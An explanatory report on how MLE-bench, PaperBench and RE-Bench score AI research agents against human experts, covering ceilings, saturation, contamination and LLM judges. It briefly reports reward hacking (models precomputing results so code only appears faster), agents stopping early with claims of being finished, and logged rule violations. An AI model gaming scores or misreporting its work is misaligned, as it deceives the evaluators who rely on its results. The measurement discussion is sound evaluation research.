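# Ceilings of AI research benchmarks scored against human experts: MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench

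## What are these benchmarks, and why compare AI with human experts?

MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench are benchmarks for artificial intelligence (AI). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, which lets researchers compare AI systems and follow progress over time. All three concern machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Today's AI systems are built this way, so the benchmarks measure how well AI does the work of building AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published MLE-bench in October 2024 and PaperBench in April 2025. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published RE-Bench in 2024. Each benchmark compares an AI system's result with what skilled people achieved on the same problem, or with a result that researchers had already published.

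The first scores were low. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found that their best system reached medal standard in 16.9% of the data science competitions. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) reported a best average of 21.0% for reproducing research papers. Scores have since risen much higher. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* dataset, which reduces METR's run logs to pass or fail, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about 97% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.5.

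MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench are among many similar benchmarks. A survey table in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) also lists RExBench, in which the system must implement 12 expert-written extensions to published papers, and MLGym, which has 13 research tasks from several areas of AI.

### Agents, scaffolds and the work of research

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To do research, it also has to open files, write and run code, read error messages and try again. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code interpreter, to carry out a task over many steps. The scaffold is the software around the model that prompts it, gives it tools and organises its attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

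The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. When Chan and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench in three different scaffolds, it won medals in 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8% of its attempts. AIDE, the best of the three, was built for this type of competition and kept prompting the model to improve its answer for up to 24 hours. The other two tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes.

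Newer models' results still depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) had agents speed up kernels, small programs that each perform one computation such as a matrix multiplication. On 23 kernels from ncnn, a software library for running vision models, GPT-5.6-luna's code ran at 0.67 times the speed of the experts' code in one scaffold and 1.11 times in another, though the margin of error on the 1.11 includes a tie. A claim that a model beats human experts always refers to that model in a particular scaffold, with a particular budget of time and computing power.

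*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. The first is coming up with ideas and choosing which to pursue. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster if it saw easy examples before hard ones, and decide that this idea deserves attention ahead of twenty others. The second is designing an experiment, which in practice means writing and debugging code and collecting data. The third is running the experiment. This can be as simple as starting the program, but a large experiment has to run on many machines, and somebody has to watch for signs of failure. The fourth is analysing the results, which often suggests the next idea.

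Existing benchmarks mostly test the coding part of AI research. They test the choice of ideas much less, and PaperBench hardly tests it at all, because the paper to be replicated already provides the idea.

### Why developers wanted the tests

AI companies are openly trying to automate AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. If AI systems can improve the methods used to build AI, each improvement may speed up the next, though shortages of computing power could slow this process.

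OpenAI's researchers cited both the possible benefits and the risks of automating AI research as reasons for building their benchmarks. They hoped it would speed up progress in medicine, climate science and AI safety. Chan and colleagues warned in their ethics statement that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than people learn to secure and control the resulting models. Starace and colleagues feared that companies would release models with very little time for risk assessment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that people who no longer work on the code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to catch errors in it. But automation could also improve oversight by giving researchers more time for checking.

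By mid-2024 three developers had included this ability in their safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a category for "model autonomy", Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered "autonomous capabilities", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered "ML R&D". The MLE-bench and PaperBench papers both name all three frameworks as possible uses for their scores. The main reason for comparing AI with human experts is that a rule that takes effect once AI can do a researcher's job is hard to apply without some measure of what researchers can do.

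METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports tests of the model on 83 tasks, including the seven from RE-Bench, all designed to be easier than actually automating AI research. METR reasoned that a model could match people on these tasks without being dangerous, but that a model that fell short probably lacked the dangerous abilities. With eight hours per task on RE-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 performed like a human expert at the 24th percentile, and METR concluded that it was unlikely to speed up AI progress significantly.

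Low scores are reassuring, but high scores, which are now common, only remove that reassurance and don't prove that the danger has arrived.

### Three yardsticks

Comparing AI with people also helps because machine learning tasks are scored in different units, such as error rate or running time. An error rate of 0.14 means little to an outsider, and it can't be meaningfully averaged with a running time of 40 seconds. A score good enough for 30th place among 1,200 teams is easy to understand and compare across tasks.

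MLE-bench compares AI with past competitors on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. It reuses 75 Kaggle competitions, and its main score is the any-medal rate, the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal.

RE-Bench compares AI agents with invited experts who work for a fixed time. METR collected 71 eight-hour runs from 61 people with professional machine learning experience, who worked in nearly the same computing environment as the agents.

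PaperBench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known results. The agent receives one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and has to rebuild its experiments from scratch. The replication score is the weighted share of the paper's grading criteria that the submission meets.

MLE-bench compares agents with the leaderboards of 75 past competitions, which offered close to $2 million in prizes and drew many people who worked hard, often for weeks or months. They worked under different conditions from the agents, which get 24 hours in the standard set-up and can use techniques developed after some of the competitions closed. RE-Bench allows a fairer comparison by inviting experts, but it has only 71 human runs over seven tasks, or about ten per task. PaperBench takes its targets from published papers, so nobody has to be hired to set them, although the OpenAI team did recruit eight people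 with doctoral training in machine learning to try four of the papers.

In the rest of this report, a human baseline is the recorded performance of people on the same or a comparable task, used to judge AI performance. A reference solution is a strong known answer to a task, regardless of who produced it or how long it took.

### Three ceilings

The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest result it can register. People discussing AI progress use the word to mean the top of the scale, the level of the experts, or the best result the task allows. These levels can be far apart, and a model may reach any one of them without reaching the others.

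In an invented example, a program takes 100 seconds to run, and the task is to make it faster. The organisers award ten points for each multiple of the original speed, up to a maximum of 100 points. Given a working day, human experts cut the run time to 20 seconds. The program cannot run in less than 2 seconds, because the machine cannot move the data through its memory any faster. Three AI models then attempt the same task.

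| | Running time | Speed-up | Points | Share of the machine's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 100 s | 1× | 10 | 2% |
| Human experts | 20 s | 5× | 50 | 10% |
| Model A | 12.5 s | 8× | 80 | 16% |
| Model B | 10 s | 10× | 100 | 20% |
| Model C | 4 s | 25× | 100 | 50% |

Model A has outscored the experts but is still below the maximum score. Model B has the maximum score, although its program takes five times the shortest time possible on the machine. Model C's program runs two and a half times as fast as model B's but doesn't score any higher.

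Now suppose the organisers had used a specialist team that reached 2.5 seconds as their experts. Models B and C would keep their full marks, but all three models would be worse than the humans. If the organisers had instead recorded only whether a model beat the original 20 seconds, the experts' level would be the top of the scale and all three models would tie. A scale's headroom is the part above the human baseline or reference solution. The first version has 50 points of headroom, and the pass-or-fail version has none. Claude Opus 4.6's 97% on RE-Bench also comes from pass-or-fail scoring, so a later model can score only slightly higher, however much better its solutions are.

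*KernelShift* gives a real example of this. Huang and colleagues calculated a minimum running time for each kernel, which is the longer of the time the chip needs to do the arithmetic at peak speed and the time it needs to move the data. This is max(W/P, Q/B), for W operations at peak speed P and Q bytes at bandwidth B. Dividing the minimum by the measured time gives the share of the hardware limit, as in the last column of the table above. On the ncnn kernels, the experts' code reached 6.8% of the limit and the strongest agents reached 17% to 19%, so the agents clearly beat the experts but were still far below the hardware limit. On six kernels that engineers at the chip designer Arm had tuned by hand, the experts reached 43% and the best agent 30%. Six kernels is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that "expert level" depends a good deal on who the experts are and how hard they worked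 on that code.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) present *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA that scores kernels by their distance from the hardware limit. They warn that simple calculations of such a limit can put it well above anything a program could attain. For most research tasks, no such limit can be calculated. Nobody knows the best possible prediction for a Kaggle dataset, for example, because nobody knows how much of the data is noise.

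Of the two OpenAI benchmarks, MLE-bench has a top score that can fall short of the best human performance, while PaperBench has one far above its human baseline. MLE-bench counts a bronze medal as much as a gold, so an agent with 75 bronze medals would score 100% even though gold medallists beat it in every competition. Chan and colleagues describe that score as comparable to the achievements of the very best Kaggle competitors, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different competitions. On PaperBench, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work on a subset of three papers, so a model could pass the human baseline with less than half of the available marks. Starace and colleagues do not expect even the original authors' code to earn full marks, because it is often incomplete or has bugs.

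### Saturation, and three ways to inflate a score

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close together, usually near the ceiling, that it no longer separates them. Models B and C are an example. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks. The paper rightly distinguishes saturation from reaching human level, since models with 55, 70 and 90 points on the invented task would all have passed the experts but could still be ranked by score. It uses a separate term, stagnation, for leading models that tie well below the ceiling, where a better model may still pull ahead.

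Contamination occurs when a model scores higher because it saw the tasks or their solutions in training. Kaggle competitions are vulnerable to it because winners often publish their methods. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known *Titanic* dataset, and it reproduced several more.

Leakage is information in a task's own files that gives away the answers. If the organisers of the invented task had left the experts' finished program in a neighbouring folder, an agent could have copied it.

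Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The US standards agency NIST traces the term to the training of AI models, where a badly designed task can reward an unintended solution. It also happens in tests. METR has seen models store a program's results in advance so that the code only appears to run faster, and Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions for some form of reward hacking. On the invented task, a program with the answer already stored might finish in a hundredth of a second and score 100 points. The machine's limit can expose this, because no program that does the whole job can finish in under 2 seconds.

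## How does MLE-bench score agents against Kaggle competitors?

Entrants in a Kaggle competition train a predictive model on data that comes with the right answers. The organisers withhold the answers to a second set of data, the test set, and rank entrants by how well their models predict them. MLE-bench gives an AI agent the same task years later and compares its score with those of the original entrants. To build it, Chan and colleagues needed competitions that they could score on their own machines, and a record of how the human entrants had done.

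### From 5,673 competitions to 75

MLE-bench draws its tasks from the 5,673 finished competitions in Meta Kaggle, a public dataset about Kaggle's contests. Removing the Community Competitions, which go through less rigorous vetting, left 586 to screen by hand. At least two machine learning engineers checked every contest that made the final set. Each had to call for skills that engineers still use and have a description clear enough to work from. The engineers also avoided datasets in wide use outside Kaggle, partly because models are more likely to have seen them in training. The final set has 75 competitions, and developers can practise on seven more.

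The tasks range from spotting cacti in aerial photographs to finding ink in ancient scrolls. Chan and colleagues sorted them by how long, excluding model training time, an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, which is a much lower standard than a medal. Low complexity means under two hours (22 competitions), medium means two to ten hours (38), and high means more than ten (15).

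The 22 low-complexity tasks also form a smaller version called MLE-bench Lite, with 158 GB of data instead of 3.3 TB. Scores on Lite tend to be higher than scores on all 75 tasks, so the two aren't comparable. The best system at launch won medals in 34.3% of its attempts on the low-complexity tasks, 8.8% on the medium ones and 10.0% on the hard ones.

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases, the OpenAI team made a new test set from the public training data, usually using a tenth of it. They checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new sets. The agents are therefore tested on different examples from the human entrants, and often have slightly less training data. This hardly matters in a contest with 100,000 photographs, but the scroll contest had only three training samples, and one of them became the whole test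 set. A contest on kidney images had eight, and three went to the test set. With so few samples, luck could easily move an agent up or down the ranking, although such errors should partly cancel out over 75 contests.

Kaggle keeps a public and a private leaderboard. Entrants see the public one during the contest, and some tune their models to it too closely. MLE-bench uses the private one instead, from copies that the team saved between May and August 2024. Agents improve every year but are still compared with the same human results.

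### What the agent may do

In the standard set-up, an agent has 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory. It must produce a file of predictions. It can check the file's format as often as it likes, but it never learns its score. Human entrants could often submit up to five files a day and see how each one ranked on the public leaderboard. An agent has to estimate its progress from a validation score, which it gets by testing itself on training data it held back.

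The predictions must come from a model the agent built for the task. Agents may not type in answers from memory or look up other people's solutions. To enforce these rules, Chan and colleagues used a language model to check the agents' logs and a plagiarism detector, Dolos, to compare their code with the top 50 public notebooks from each contest. A similarity above 60% disqualifies an attempt until a person has reviewed it. No medal-winning attempt at launch exceeded that threshold. The language model flagged some of the winning attempts, but human reviewers found no violations.

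One pass through the 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 hours of GPU time, and MLE-bench recommends at least three passes because agents' results vary widely from run to run.

### Medals as pass marks

After the agent finishes, the grading program finds where the agent's score would have placed on the private leaderboard. It then applies Kaggle's medal rules, which depend on the number of teams.

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
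|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Best 40% | Best 20% | Best 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Best 40% | Best 20% | First 10 places |
| 250 to 999 | First 100 places | First 50 places | First 10 places, plus 0.2% of the number of teams |
| 1,000 or more | Best 10% | Best 5% | First 10 places, plus 0.2% of the number of teams |

In a contest with 1,200 teams, bronze extends to 120th place and silver to 60th. Gold goes to the top 12, which is 10 plus 0.2% of the teams (2.4, rounded down to 2). MLE-bench applies the same rules to every contest, including those where Kaggle gave no medals.

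The any-medal rate ignores the medal's colour. In this example, 1st, 30th and 120th place each count as one success, and 121st place counts as a failure. Beating all 1,200 teams by a wide margin adds no more to the rate than narrowly winning the last bronze. The main score therefore can't measure improvement above its pass mark, like the pass-or-fail version of the invented speed task.

The pass mark is also much harder to reach in some contests than in others. In a contest with 50 teams, an agent can win bronze by finishing 20th, ahead of 60% of the field, while in the larger contest it has to finish ahead of 90%. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of searching for solutions on 17 of the Lite tasks. The 306 final submissions won 31 golds, but 17 of those golds came from a single 50-team contest about insulting comments. On nine of the 17 tasks, no submission won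 a medal.

The cactus contest had 1,221 teams, and 150 of them tied on a perfect score of 1. Bronze would normally extend to 122nd place, so only a perfect score earns a medal. *MLZero* (2025) lists a cut-off of 1.0000 for gold, silver and bronze, with the median team at 0.9991. Ko and colleagues point out that a submission scoring 0.99996 wins no medal. In a contest on toxic comments, the bronze and gold cut-offs differ by only 0.001 (0.9864 and 0.9874).

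Ko and colleagues prefer to report the percentage of human entries that a submission beats, because any-medal rates can hide differences between methods. Two of their six methods each won 11 medals in 51 attempts, but one beat 47.2% of the human entries on average and the other 36.9%. The weaker method also failed to produce a valid file 11 times, against twice for the stronger one. Percentiles are more informative than medals below and just above the bronze line, but an agent that beats everyone scores 100 however large its margin. MLE-bench also records raw scores, which can keep improving after an agent has passed every human, but averaging them would be meaningless because they mix error rates and accuracies from 75 different contests.

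### Counting several attempts

An agent may win a medal on one run and fail on the next. To measure what repeated attempts are worth, Chan and colleagues used pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, an earlier OpenAI paper about short programming problems. If an agent has made n runs at a competition and c of them won a medal, then

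pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those picks that contain only failures. Suppose an agent makes four runs and one wins a medal. There are six ways to pick two runs out of four, and three of them miss the successful run. So pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, while pass@1 is 0.25. MLE-bench averages pass@k over the 75 competitions.

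Chen and colleagues show that putting a measured success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)² gives an estimate that is too low on average, because it treats a rate measured on a few runs as if it were exact. For the success rate of 0.25, the formula gives about 0.44.

They also note that pass@k amounts to letting an all-knowing judge choose the best of the k attempts. Chan and colleagues defended its use in a conference talk, arguing that when a task has an automatic score, people can run many attempts and keep the best one. That is only partly true of Kaggle, where the score that decides the medals stays hidden until the competition ends. An agent has to choose by its validation score, which can be misleading. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), choosing the final submission by its hidden test score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points in earlier experiments. A pass@8 score is therefore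 an upper limit on what an agent could win with the same eight runs if it had to enter only one.

### The results of October 2024

At launch the OpenAI team tested four models in the AIDE scaffold.

| Model | Valid submission | Above the median team | Gold medal | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 82.8% | 29.4% | 9.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 54.9% | 14.4% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
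| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 51.1% | 12.9% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 27.3% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of the competitions on average, and more than half of those medals were gold. It averaged seven golds per run of the benchmark, while people need five to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues warn against taking this comparison literally, because some of the competitions never awarded medals and the agents often had newer technology than the human entrants.

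Many failures had mundane causes. Almost half of GPT-4o's attempts ended without a valid submission file, even though it could have checked the format at any time. Agents also ended runs early by running commands that overfilled the machine's memory or disk, and they rarely accounted for how long their code would take.

With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview won a medal in 34.1% of competitions, about double its rate with one attempt. GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one.

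Adding GPUs made no clear difference to GPT-4o's results. It won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the margins of error overlap. The team read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. GPT-4o's medal rate rose to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly. Its medal count sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one that looked better on the validation data.

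The choice of scaffold greatly affected GPT-4o's score, but it matters less for newer models. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran recent models in different scaffolds with equal time and hardware. Scores improved most, by far, when the model could open files and run code itself. Elaborate search strategies and teams of agents brought no significant further gain. On 30 of the competitions, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% of its attempts in one plain, continuous session, compared with 47.1% in the best of four specialised scaffolds. Those runs used a more powerful GPU than the standard A10, so the figures don't compare directly with the launch results. However, current scores on the full benchmark are also far above the 16.9% reported at launch.

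### Had the models seen the answers?

Chan and colleagues ran two tests to find out whether contamination had raised GPT-4o's score.

MLE-bench tested whether GPT-4o did better on competitions that were more familiar to its base model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text that was in its training data. The paper therefore measured familiarity as the average probability that the base model assigned to the text of each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are typically by winners explaining their methods. GPT-4o did no better on the competitions with higher averages.

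For the other test, they rewrote all 75 task descriptions to disguise where the tasks came from, removing each contest's name and every mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of its attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

These tests are sensible but limited, even for GPT-4o. The margins of error allow for a true difference of about two percentage points, which is large for a model that scores 8.5%. The disguise was also thin. In the paper's printed example, about predicting magnetic interactions in molecules, the rewritten description keeps the original file and column names, which a model that had studied the contest might recognise.

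Each test measured what only one model had memorised, so the results can't be applied to later models. Newer models have learned from newer collections of text, which may include more of Kaggle and MLE-bench's own published code. A model that fails to produce a valid file almost half the time may also gain little from knowing the winning method, while a stronger model could carry it out. Chan and colleagues say that their results guarantee nothing about future models, and they suggest adding new competitions regularly. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) says that nobody has actively maintained the public evaluation since its release.

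Other researchers have since checked newer agents for copying. In *MLE-STAR* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared an agent's solutions with 25 popular discussion posts from seven contests and rated all the solutions sufficiently new. Brilliantov and colleagues compared their agent's code with 1,350 human solutions and found no suspicious overlap in any of 924,750 pairs. The agent's code overlapped less with the human solutions than those solutions did with each other.

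This is good evidence against copied code, but an agent can still reuse a winner's idea by writing new code for it. In a contest on diagnosing eye disease, two models in Brilliantov's study labelled the test images with their own predictions and then trained on those labels. The paper calls this an independent rediscovery of a technique popular on Kaggle. The models could equally have learned it from their training data, much as human competitors learn techniques by reading about them. That would count as ordinary expertise rather than contamination if the technique also works on new problems, but old contests can't show whether it does.

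### What a score of 100% would mean

To score 100%, an agent would have to win a medal in every attempt at every contest. Chan and colleagues compare such an agent to the nine people who have at least as many medals as the benchmark has contests, but those people's medals need not be mostly gold. One of the nine, lucamassaron, has 5 golds, 38 silvers and 46 bronzes, according to the page *Kaggle Achievements*.

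In one respect, the agent's task would be harder than that of the nine competitors. They chose which contests to enter, over many years, and could enter others without winning anything. The agent must attempt all 75, including the cactus contest, where only a perfect score passes, and it has only a day for each.

In other respects, the agent has an easier time than the human competitors did. Some of the task files leak the answers, and the agent's tools are newer. *AutoMind* (2025) notes that most of the tasks date from before 2023 and several from 2018 or earlier. Agents in Brilliantov's study entered the 2019 eye disease contest with ConvNeXt, an image recognition design from 2022 that the people on the leaderboard did not have. An agent that wins a medal there has matched the strong entrants of 2019 with the help of three more years of research, and it might place much lower if the same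 people entered again today.

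## How does PaperBench score the reproduction of published papers?

PaperBench has no leaderboard like MLE-bench's. An agent's score depends on how much of a published paper it manages to reproduce.

### Twenty papers without their code

Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning had selected for talks or special notice. They excluded papers whose experiments needed several machines at once, new data from human participants or a closed model such as GPT-4. They also wanted an author of each paper to help write its grading criteria. They asked 42 authors, and 20 agreed. The papers range from reinforcement learning to language models, but the single-machine limit excludes the huge training runs behind commercial models.

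The agent receives the paper and an addendum, in which the paper's author clarifies ambiguous details and lists anything that need not be reproduced. The agent must then write all the code, which makes the task much harder than it would be if the code were supplied. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *RECLAIM* that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, which supplies the authors' code. On PaperBench, the agent may search the web but may not open the authors' code or other people's replications. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden addresses, found 10 violations in 646 runs, and scored all 10 as zero.

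The agent submits a folder of code with a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all the experiments. The organisers copy the folder to a fresh machine with one A10 GPU and run the script there, so they can tell its output from results the agent left in the folder. At launch, each script could run for up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took only 5.5 minutes on average. Most probably crashed early or covered very little of the experimental work.

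### A tree of pass-or-fail criteria

PaperBench grades each submission against the paper's rubric, a set of criteria that the agent does not see. Each rubric took several weeks to write because the PaperBench team and the paper's author reviewed it repeatedly. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total, and a submission passes or fails each criterion in its paper's rubric.

PaperBench uses three types of criteria. All three appear in the rubric for a paper about predicting what a language model will forget during further training. A Code Development criterion requires the submission to contain code that generates a particular model's answers to a test set. An Execution criterion requires the script to have run a simplified version of the prediction method in every setting and recorded the scores. A Result Match criterion requires the simplified version to score worse on average, as the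 paper reported.

Starace and colleagues included two types of criteria besides Result Match in the rubrics to give partial credit. Replication means matching a paper's results, but if the rubrics had scored only that, nearly every early attempt would have scored close to zero.

The criteria form a tree, in which related criteria are grouped together and groups belong to larger groups. Each item's weight reflects its importance relative to the other items in its group, not its difficulty. A criterion scores 1 or 0, and a group scores the weighted average of its members. The score at the top of the tree is the replication score.

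Suppose a paper proposes a new training rule for image classifiers. Its rubric has a method group with a weight of 2 and an experiment group with a weight of 3. An agent tries to reproduce the paper but leaves out part of the training rule.

| Group | Criterion | Type | Weight in group | Share of total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | Code implements the new rule | Code Development | 3 | 30% | Fail |
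| Method (2) | Code prepares the images as described | Code Development | 1 | 10% | Pass |
| Experiment (3) | Code compares the new rule with the old one | Code Development | 1 | 15% | Pass |
| Experiment (3) | Script runs the comparison | Execution | 1 | 15% | Pass |
| Experiment (3) | New rule is more accurate | Result Match | 2 | 30% | Fail |

The method group scores (3 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.25, and the experiment group scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The replication score is (2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.4, or 40%, although the agent passed three of the five criteria. A criterion's share of the replication score is its share of its group's weight times the group's share of the total weight, so the last criterion counts for 2/4 × 3/5 = 30%.

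PaperBench's rubrics have 3,674 Code Development criteria, 4,076 Execution criteria and only 566 Result Match criteria. These counts are a poor guide to the weights. One paper, on neural networks for physics equations, has 1,963 criteria and another has 69, but each paper counts for a twentieth of the final average.

### A language model as judge

A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the judge. For each criterion, the judge processes the paper and the most relevant files in the submission, then grades the submission as pass or fail.

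For Result Match criteria, the judge sees the script, its log and its output files, but not the rest of the source code. A program that wrote the paper's numbers into a file might pass these criteria, though it should fail the code criteria. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out such loopholes. In Salunkhe and colleagues' test of paper reproduction, a number copied from the paper reduces the whole score to zero.

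To check the judge, the OpenAI team graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the judge's decisions with their own. The judge achieved an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. Grading with the judge cost about $66 per paper. The larger model o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, and the team estimated that a human grader would cost $1,200, based on 12 hours at $100 an hour.

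The judge was most reliable on Result Match criteria, with an F1 of 0.94, and least reliable on Code Development, with 0.72. It is easier to check whether a number agrees with the paper than whether a long program does what the paper describes.

Newer judges have done about as well on related tasks. In *SA-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with human graders on about 87% of 200 sampled claims about reproduced code. Salunkhe and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to decide whether whole reproductions had succeeded and measured an F1 of 0.82 against human graders.

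### What judge errors do to high scores

The judge's errors don't simply cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge tends to raise low scores and lower high ones. If a submission truly meets a share θ of the criteria, its expected score is

measured score = s × θ + (1 − r) × (1 − θ)

Here s is the share of met criteria that the judge passes, and r is the share of unmet criteria that it fails. For simplicity, suppose that all criteria have equal weight and that s and r are both 0.83. A submission that meets 20% of the criteria would then score about 30%, and one that meets 90% would score about 76%. A perfect submission would score 83%, because the judge would wrongly fail 17% of the criteria and there would be no unmet criteria for it to wrongly pass.

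The judge's real error rates must vary between submissions. If it wrongly passed 17% of unmet criteria in every submission, no agent could average much below 17%, yet o3-mini averaged 2.6% at launch. Missing code is presumably easy to spot. Judging a long, nearly correct submission is a different task, so the judge's accuracy on the partial replications may not carry over to it.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for correcting the measured score, but the result depends heavily on the judge's error rates. If s and r are both 0.83, a measured score of 80% corresponds to a true score of about 95%. If s is 0.90 instead, the true score is about 86%. Judge errors also make it harder to rank strong agents. With s and r both at 0.83, a true difference of five points shrinks to 3.3, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest remaining bias can put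 the wrong model ahead in a near tie.

Changing the judge can raise or lower scores overall. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, found that one judge passed 6 of 30 submissions on a particular check and another passed 12, although both ranked the agents similarly. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests that includes a version of PaperBench, therefore advise users to keep the same judge when they compare models.

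### Eight people and four papers

The eight participants in PaperBench's human baseline had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one, and all had passed a technical test. They made three independent attempts at each of the four papers, and the team assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about replicating. Most attempts used one A10 GPU, as the agents did, but four used a faster A100. Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the baseline does not measure unaided human work.

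The participants worked part-time over four weeks. After the first week, the team graded all three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue. The team counted both the hours people worked and the hours their machines ran experiments unattended. One of the four extended attempts ended at 24 hours, so the 48-hour comparison covers only three papers. On those, o1 scored 26.6%, compared with the human baseline of 41.4%.

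The team ran o1 for 36 hours and graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. o1 started well ahead of the humans because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score barely rose after the first hour. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and were ahead after 24 hours. If the experiment had stopped at 12 hours, it would have shown o1 outperforming the experts in April 2025.

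The 41.4% comes from just three attempts, each the best of three, while o1's score is an average over repeated runs. This difference favours the humans, but two days is a short time to reproduce a paper. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier project that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. That project counted success differently, but its result suggests that people can do much better than 41.4% with more time.

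### The scores of April 2025

At launch, each agent had 12 hours per paper and attempted all 20 papers three times. The basic scaffold let an agent stop at any time. The iterative scaffold removed that option and prompted the model to take one step at a time.

| | Scaffold | Replication score | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Basic | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
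| o1 | Basic | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Basic | 6.0% | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 4.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Basic | 3.2% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | Basic | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| o1 | Iterative | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts (3 papers) | None | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

In the basic scaffold, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve. The iterative scaffold raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two models depended on the scaffold. Scores also varied between runs with the same scaffold. On one paper, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three runs.

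The agents earned almost all their points for code and matched hardly any of the published results. Even the best human attempts matched only 8.9% of the results by weight. Judging by the human scores, code criteria carry very roughly 40% to 50% of the weight on those three papers. If so, a submission with perfect code that was never run could score about as much as the humans did.

Salunkhe and colleagues found that agents often succeed partially without replicating a paper's result. They chose one result in advance from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference, and counted a reproduction as successful only if the agent's own experiment came close enough to that result. On papers that came with code but no trained model, their strongest agent achieved at least a partial result in 67% of its runs and full success in 27%. The papers without code are the closest match to PaperBench, and the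 best of four agents succeeded on 15% of them. The agents did not use the strongest models available in 2026.

### The cheaper Code-Dev version

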